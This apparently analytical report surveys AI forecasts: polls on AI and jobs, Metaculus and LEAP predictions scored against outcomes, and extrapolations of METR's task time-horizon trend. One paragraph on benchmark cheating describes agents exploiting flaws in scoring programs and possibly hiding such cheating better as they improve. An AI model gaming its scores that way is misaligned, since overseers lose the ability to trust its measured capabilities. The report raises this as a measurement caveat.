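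Some simple arithmetic limits how much this can explain. The median share who are unsure is 34% in middle-income countries and 22% in high-income ones, a difference of 12 points. Even if all those additional undecided people would have chosen "fewer jobs" once they had heard about AI, the middle-income figure would rise only from 36% to 48%, still 7 points short of 55%. If they divided in the same way as their compatriots who have an opinion, it would rise to about 43%, which closes roughly a third of the gap. (These are medians of different lists of countries, so the sums are approximate.)

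The comparison between India and the United States is similar. The two countries differ by 42 points on "fewer jobs" and by 21 points on "not sure", so indecision can account for at most half of the first gap.

Awareness could also change the opinions of people who already have one. But the share of people who have heard a lot about AI differs by only 23 points between the two groups of countries. For this effect to produce the whole 19-point gap, those people would have to be about 80 points more likely than others in the same country to expect job losses. Pew found that they were more likely to expect job losses in only around half of the countries. Awareness therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

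Much of the remaining difference between countries reflects optimism. About one in five Indians and more than one in four Nigerians expect AI to create jobs, compared with 4% of Australians. People in fast-growing economies may have seen new technology arrive together with new work, and expect the same again. This is a guess that we can't check directly with the poll.

### Age, occupations and language

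Rich countries give gloomier answers than poor ones, and the gap would probably be wider if their populations had similar age profiles. Pew Research Center found that in a number of countries, including Canada, France, Sweden, India and Indonesia, adults under 35 are more likely than those over 50 to expect job losses. In India, 33% of the younger group expect them, compared with 20% of the older group. Rich countries have older populations, which should lower their overall figures where this pattern holds.

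A shortage of workers could also make people less worried about their jobs, because in a country with too few young people AI might fill vacancies instead of replacing staff. South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, yet it ties with Australia for the most worry about jobs. This is evidence against the theory, though one country isn't enough to refute it.

The mix of occupations is a more plausible cause. Today's AI is much better at office work than at farming or building, and middle-income countries have fewer office workers. If that shaped people's answers, more people in poorer countries would probably say that AI won't make much difference. The countries with published figures show little sign of this. In India 12% chose that answer and in Peru 8%, compared with 10% in the United States, 11% in Australia and 15% in Greece. This is only a rough test, because people were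 predicting the effect on the whole country and may not have been thinking of their own work.

Translation can also shift answers, since "jobs" or "artificial intelligence" may have different associations in another language. But translation can't explain the 15-point gap between Australia and the United Kingdom, which are both rich and English-speaking. That gap is not much smaller than the 19 points between the typical high-income and middle-income country. Translation may still distort particular comparisons, and the published percentages don't show by how much.

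### Expecting job losses and welcoming AI

South Korea is the clearest example of how people can expect AI to cut jobs without opposing it. Three-quarters of South Koreans expect fewer jobs, but only 18% are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 61% are equally concerned and excited and 21% are more excited than concerned. In the United States, where slightly fewer people expect job losses, 52% are more concerned than excited and 9% are more excited than concerned. A shortage of workers might help explain why South Koreans are less concerned, although most still expect job losses despite the shortage.

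Across the 37 countries, a median of 37% of people are more concerned than excited about AI, and 41% feel both equally. Israel is the only country where more people are mainly excited than mainly concerned. Search Engine Journal notes that Pew found these feelings are much less closely related to GDP per person than expectations about jobs are.

Younger adults more often expect job losses, but in 15 countries people over 50 are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. In many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to predict job losses, yet they tend to feel better about the technology. In Germany, 26% of them are mainly concerned, compared with 41% of people who have heard little or nothing.

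These feelings can change quickly. Pew Research Center found that the share of people who are mainly concerned rose within a year by 9 points in Sweden, 8 in Poland and 7 in the Netherlands. In the United States the overall share barely moved, but the share among adults under 35 rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

Among researchers, too, expecting HLMI early goes with mixed views of it. In the 2023 survey, the median Asian-educated respondent gave a 15% chance that HLMI would be extremely good for humanity, against 10% for the median North American-educated one. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that, on a separate question about whether AI will cause human extinction, the median was 10% for the Asian-educated group and 5% for researchers educated in North America or Europe.

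## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and their record so far

AI Impacts does not score its survey respondents, so nobody knows which of them forecast well. Prediction platforms and standing panels question the same people repeatedly, ask about events due within a year or two as well as about AGI, and compare the answers with what happened. Many of the short-term forecasts can now be checked, and in most of them AI did better than the forecasters expected.

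### Two questions on Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus by spreading their probability over possible dates, and they can revise their forecast at any time. Metaculus says the published date is the median of these forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and that it also computes a second figure that favours people with good records. Participants earn points when a question resolves, rather than trading shares as they would on a prediction market. A question about AGI could take decades to resolve, so points are a weak incentive to think hard about it.

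Two of the site's questions concern AGI. A user listed only as Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The title of an early version was more ambitious: Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single system that can

- pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human) at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
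- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of language puzzles;
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to discuss what it is doing, so that nobody can qualify by bolting four separate programs together.

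The harder question is about a "general AI system", and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the conditions such a system must meet. It must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, given a suitable robot body, and average 90% on a broad set of exam questions. Longterm Wiki gives the fourth condition as a programming test called APPS.

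Both lists are odd substitutes for "can do nearly all intellectual work". The easier one also rules out models trained on more than ten SAT papers, which almost certainly excludes any model trained on much of the web. AI companies have no obvious commercial reason to train a model without those papers, so the date for the easier list can move later because nobody attempts the tests, even while AI improves quickly.

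### How the dates have moved

| When read | Median for "weakly general" AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| During 2020 | 2032 (August) | About 50 years away |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| March 2023 | A little over 2 years away | About 10 years away |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
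| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first figure comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the 50-year wait comes from 80,000 Hours. The readings of 2032 and 2047 are from a comment under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* and apparently refer to the easier question. The March 2023 readings are from Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. Longterm Wiki saved the March 2026 reading, and the other later dates come from copies of Metaculus's own pages.

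In March 2023, Metaculus forecast that the easier milestone was about two years away. The wait was 20 months when the forecast date was April 2027, and two years in June 2026. AI improved enormously over those three years, so the date probably kept moving later more because of the tests than because of the technology. By October 2026 the forecast wait had shrunk to ten months. That month's forecast gave a 25% probability to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Presumably some participants either thought that an existing system qualified and Metaculus had yet to recognise it, or had not updated their old forecasts.

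The forecast date for general AI moved more than three decades earlier between 2020 and 2023, and has since moved in both directions. It moved two years later in the year to February 2026, and 27 months earlier between the June and October copies of Metaculus. Forecasters who expect to revise a forecast in a particular direction should do so at once, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people are reacting too slowly. The revisions from 2020 to 2023 look like such a run, but those since then do not, so there is little reason to assume that the date will keep getting earlier.

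Forecasts depend at least as much on who makes them as on when they are made. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters gave general AI, under the same definition, a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters who follow AI closely, gave it about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, which explains some of the difference. The rest may be because Samotsvety knows more about AI, or because people who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to join such a group. 80,000 Hours suspects a similar bias among Metaculus's participants.

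### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the forecasters for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which launched in June 2025. By the institute's count, the panel had 339 experts in its early rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. They answer new questions every month, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

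In the first three rounds, the four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between them, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. People from industry were not noticeably more optimistic than economists. But only 20 of the 76 people from industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the result is weak evidence about the views of staff at the leading companies.

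The panel's AGI forecast dates from spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specifies that AI must match the top tenth of 2025 professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one would be enough to delay AGI.

The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, in what year. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

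Without the condition that it happens before 2100, the experts' chances are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall even-odds year at about 2057. (This is approximate, since the median of several people's answers to one question need not combine neatly with their median answer to another.)

A few weeks after the LEAP panel answered, Metaculus's date for general AI was February 2033. Part of the gap between the two forecasts exists because LEAP sets a higher standard for intellectual work, although it does not require robotic skills. Asking when people will *agree* may also contribute to the gap.

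### Predicting what the panel will say

A vote can settle a question about a panel's future opinion, but each answer mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about the other panelists. Somebody who expects AGI in 2040, and expects half the panel to need five years to accept it, should answer 2045. The panel was due to run for only three years after its first rounds, so any later vote is hypothetical.

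An earlier LEAP question caused an open dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute set out three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer. Respondents estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's estimate was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute described the 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

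Two respondents with very different expectations could both answer 23% for the "rapid" scenario. Suppose one is sure that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 23% of the panel will judge "rapid" the closer match. This respondent should answer 23%, despite giving the rapid scenario as written no chance at all. The other sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody votes "rapid", expects no such votes otherwise, and should also answer 23%. Respondents also cannot express a belief that progress will be slower than in all three scenarios, because "slow" would still be the best match.

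After a critic raised this, a member of the institute's staff agreed that the figures should not appear without the words "best matching" and promised to revise the report. At least one of the panel's forecasters had also misread the question. The correction deals with how the institute reported the answers, but no one can now determine what each respondent meant.

The 2026 AGI question is better in this respect because an answer of 80% means an 80% probability of one definite event, a majority vote.

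### Forecasts that can be scored

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. He had joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could compare his own answers with those of the other panellists. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers an earlier test, a survey in which the AI Digest asked 421 forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030.

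| Measure and target date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest median) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
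| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When LEAP began, 23% of its experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would master it by the end of 2030. Todd expected a score of 97% in 2030. AI scored 94% on the problems more than three years earlier.

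Todd says that he misjudged the arithmetic of test scores. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are often a better guide to progress than the score p. If the odds double at a steady pace from a starting score of 2%, the score runs 2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84, 91. Progress looks negligible, then sudden, and then slow again, even though the pace is constant. Todd's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 imply that the odds would double about one and a half times a year. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026 they doubled at a rate of about six times a year, so the arithmetic explains only part of his error. He also underestimated the pace, because he was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

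LEAP made the same kind of mistake with the time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the spring 2026 round opened. A rise to 3.4 hours by December would mean a doubling about every seven months. METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd's year-end forecast of six hours seemed on track in October.

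The revenue forecasts failed for a different reason. The AI Digest's form gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even a forecaster who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year. Todd's later median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 now looks too high.

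Forecasters' largest miss was in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. LEAP's median expert later gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Nobody has formally validated it yet, but Todd notes that hundreds of less famous open problems had been solved by October.

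### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Todd judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute had found the same order in its first large tournament, in 2022. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that later occurred on four AI questions, while the experts gave 24.6%. On one of these questions, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

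The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies, so this was not general pessimism about technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to get much cheaper than it did, and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much in 2024 as they actually did. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend.

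The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In spring 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The 65% figure, from February, averaged predictions within categories first. Averaging all the predictions directly would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. They were grading their own work, although they preferred the less flattering method. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion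 a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Company leaders were also too optimistic, but Todd thinks only slightly. He says anyone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have done pretty well. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that collects the most prominent public predictions, shows a much worse record. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The failures include three by company leaders, all due in 2025: Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce.

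These verdicts are compatible, because a promise that comes true nine months late counts as a miss in the Ledger but as nearly a success for Todd. The Ledger's sample is also very small, and predictions that attract attention tend to be extreme.

Most of the promises about AGI itself are still open. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". Altman expected AGI before the end of Donald Trump's term, in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years, so treating the companies as having a single view means averaging quite different forecasts. Applied to Amodei's dates, Todd's rule of thumb gives a range from the end of 2026 to about the end of 2033, but this is a large extrapolation because the rule is based on short-range promises.

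### Where forecasters rightly expected little

Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he judges that it has had none. The AI Digest's forecasters overestimated the public reaction. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%.

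Many fast forecasters had also predicted the employment result, so it does not favour either side. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. The forecasts on which the two sides differ have not yet resolved. Amodei suggested in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend had continued.

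The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1% in November 2024. If the figure of 5.7% for the end of 2025 is comparable, the share grew by about a third in a year, and at that rate it would pass 18% in late 2029. So far, this forecast looks only slightly too low, whereas the experts' forecasts of test scores were off by years.

### From this record to a date for AGI

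Forecasters who expect fast progress argue that people who underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026 are probably underestimating it for the 2030s as well. There are several reasons to give this argument less weight, but not to dismiss it.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has argued publicly for short timelines. However, the institute had set the LEAP questions in advance, and he reports the one forecast on which he was probably too optimistic. A more serious problem is that the misses are not independent. The same few models set the records in mathematics, coding and software tasks, so misjudging how fast those models improve makes several forecasts wrong at once.

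It is also easier for AI companies to build systems that do well on tests than systems that do jobs well, because test answers can be checked, and Epoch AI notes that some people work specifically on raising benchmark scores. Todd had expected this to create a larger gap in mathematics between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, but the gap turned out to be small. That counts against the sceptics, but only in mathematics, where proofs can be checked.

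The AI Digest survey offers the most direct evidence on whether short-range accuracy makes a forecaster's AGI date more credible. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risks. A good record over one year is therefore little help in identifying who has the right date for AGI. Epoch AI suggests this is because someone can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades, if they think benchmarks measure only a small part of what a job requires.

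LEAP's forecasts show how much an AGI date can depend on how an expert interprets an early milestone. In spring 2026 its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and, if AGI comes this century, expected a panel to agree by 2050 that it had arrived. Suppose AI reaches the eight-hour mark in early 2027, after one year instead of four. An expert who still thinks 20 years of work separate the two milestones should move the AGI date only to 2047. An expert who concludes that the whole forecast was too slow by a factor of four should cut those 20 years to five and expect AGI in about 2032.

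## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Many of the earliest forecasts for AGI are based on METR's chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The time horizon of the best models has been doubling every few months. Forecasters can extend this trend to tasks that take people a month or a year, but the date they get depends on which success rate and which period of the trend they use.

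### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

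METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. AI agents then try each task several times, and for each agent METR fits a logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit sets two numbers. The steepness β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h divided by 4^(1/β).

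For example, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to the chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Its 80% horizon is about 3.1 hours. These two horizons give a β of about 0.84 and predicted success rates of 91% on one-hour tasks and 18% on 100-hour tasks. METR had no 100-hour tasks, so the 18% is an extrapolation.

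A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon describes the average success rate across tasks of that length, and the rate for individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

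### Three doubling times from one series

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
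| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours | – | 3.1 hours |

The figures up to GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. The figures for the next three models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting between the two sets of figures. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours before the correction, so the effect on the table is small.

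METR has published several doubling times, and they differ mainly in where the data begin:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 to November 2025 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 to November 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

The often-quoted doubling time of seven months is for the longest window. Kwa and colleagues first measured it as 207 days, on models up to early 2025. The "four months" figure roughly matches the window from 2023. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days, or just under three months, grows 17-fold.

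A short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual model can shift the result. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models when they first looked at the trend from 2024, and had little confidence in it. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. Replacing some of them shortened the doubling time from 2024 by 20 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

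A forum post titled *METR Time Horizons* acknowledges that growth has sped up, to about tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budget, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. The post's median forecast is nevertheless three years to AGI.

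### From two working days to a working year

Getting from a horizon h to a target length T takes log₂(T/h) doublings. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours, which is 7 doublings. From the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours it is 9.3 doublings. Counting from May 2026:

| Doubling time | Year-long tasks at 50% success | Year-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months (January 2028) | 27 months (August 2028) |
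| 4 months | 28 months (September 2028) | 37 months (June 2029) |
| 7 months | 49 months (June 2030) | 65 months (October 2031) |

So the same chart gives dates almost four years apart, mostly because of differences in the doubling time. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by 7 to 16 months.

An employer may want a success rate much higher than 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If the curve for Mythos Preview held at 99%, its horizon there would be about four minutes. Year-long tasks at 99% would then be nearly 15 doublings away, which means 2031 if each doubling takes four months and 2035 if each takes seven. Those dates depend heavily on the part of the curve with the least data, but they show how somebody can accept METR's trend in full and still expect reliable automation in the mid-2030s.

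The forecast also depends on the task length chosen as the target. Kwa and colleagues chose one month (167 working hours), partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Extending the trend from 2019, they expected AI to reach that length around mid-2029. A month is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, so AI would reach it in mid-2027 if each doubling took four months, or in spring 2028 if each took seven. Progress since the paper has therefore been well ahead of its main trend, though this is still measured on software tasks and at 50% success. For these to be dates for AGI, AI would also have to keep up in every other kind of intellectual work.

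METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined some of that other work, including self-driving and using software through its graphical interface. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, though the data were less robust. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold difference in horizon adds 3.3 doublings, which take between 13 and 23 months at the two slower rates.

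### Tidy tasks and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He points to limitations that METR itself lists: a computer scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

METR's best evidence on whether the trend holds for messier work is in its original paper. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. If that holds in real jobs, tidy tasks overstate what AI can do now but not how fast it is improving, and forecasts based on them are too early by a fixed number of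 doublings. But METR scored even the messier half of its tasks automatically, and it reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead.

The people METR timed also lacked context. When METR tried the method on a few problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. On that evidence, a task that METR rates at 16 hours might take an experienced insider between one and three hours. Measuring against insiders would add two to four doublings to the extrapolation.

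These extrapolations can now be checked against data on real work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Naam's case against the forecasters' curves relies on these data. It holds at 80% success but is much less clear at 50%. Fitting a curve of METR's type to the four percentages, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 50% horizon therefore doubles every five months, which is between METR's slower rates. The 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16.

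These calculations are rough. The 80% points are far below the shortest tasks in the data, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some progress. Still, the level is close to what we would expect from METR's comparison of insiders and contractors, so the gap between 2 and 16 hours doesn't necessarily mean that METR's measurements are wrong. The weak growth at 80% is the better argument for slow forecasts, because a company needs reliable agents if it wants to leave their work unsupervised.

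### Long tasks, cheating and the shape of the curve

METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Its larger set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein warns that the newest measurements are "extremely noisy". The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a difference of 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress if task length doubles every four months. METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable, so Mythos Preview is right at the limit of what the test can reliably measure.

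The noise also makes it hard to tell whether a new model is a big improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but almost the same 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model. When METR changed its tasks, this rose to 49 minutes, while the model's 50% horizon barely changed.

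Kwa and colleagues reply that these errors mostly affect all models alike. An unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's time horizon, so the slope of the line is more reliable than any single point on it. This defence is weaker for the few longest tasks, because errors there affect only the newest models and so change the slope.

Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased group of people. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR used only the successes. If slower people tended to give up, the recorded lengths of hard tasks are too short, and this bias would probably lead METR to underestimate the horizons of recent models.

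METR's newest work, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published in November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Fast forecasters can reply that models on the old chart once failed at hour-long coding tasks too. But reinforcement learning, which drove much of the improvement in coding, is less suited to open-ended work.

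Cheating can also inflate the results. An agent may find a flaw in the scoring program and pass without doing the task. METR searches its records for signs of this, and human reviewers examine suspicious runs and correct the scores where necessary. It also revised or removed tasks that made cheating easy. But reviewers can only correct the cheating they notice. Mother Jones cites the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a prominent sign that models may pursue a good score even when this goes against their designers' wishes. A constant amount of undetected cheating would raise the trend line without changing its slope. If better models are better at hiding it, the line would also be too steep.

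METR's formula treats each doubling of the time a task takes humans as an equal step in difficulty for AI. The statistician William Fithian questioned this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks get barely more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

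That casts doubt on part of the speed-up since 2024. GPT-4o, released that spring, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes by December, so the best models crossed the easy stretch just as the 89-day window began. But Fithian finds that METR's assumption works fairly well above 30 minutes, and growth there has been fast too. The horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling every three and a third months. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, it would have doubled every five months.

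### A second trend

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is one way around the shortage of long tasks. It combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, adjusting for how hard each benchmark is. Researchers can extend the scale upwards by adding new tests, without having to time people on tasks that take weeks.

METR used the index when it estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimate compares the months since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument harder to maintain. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI used a similar measure on its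 own models and found only a small increase in pace.

"Twice as fast" is meaningful only if every point on the index represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so scores can't show whether progress is speeding up. This is a serious problem for claims about acceleration on the ECI, because its points have no meaning outside the index.

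Lewis's argument applies less to time horizons, because people care about hours of human work as a unit, and the date at which AI can do year-long tasks is definite even if some doublings are harder than others. The argument still affects the extrapolation, because the next seven doublings may not be as easy as the last seven.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project expects the doublings to get easier. Its three-stage forecasting model uses METR's time horizons. In this model, AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste" (skill in choosing which experiments to run), and then improves itself at an accelerating rate. The automated coder marks the end of the first stage.

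According to the AI Futures Project, the original version of the model uses time horizons to set the "effective compute" needed for an automated coder. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecaster judges how long a time horizon such a coder would need, and the model uses METR's trend to estimate the effective compute that corresponds to it. A forecast of when companies will have that much effective compute then gives the date. Slower growth in compute therefore delays the automated coder.

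The assumption about easier doublings has a large effect. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. More strikingly, the times of *all* future doublings add up to

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

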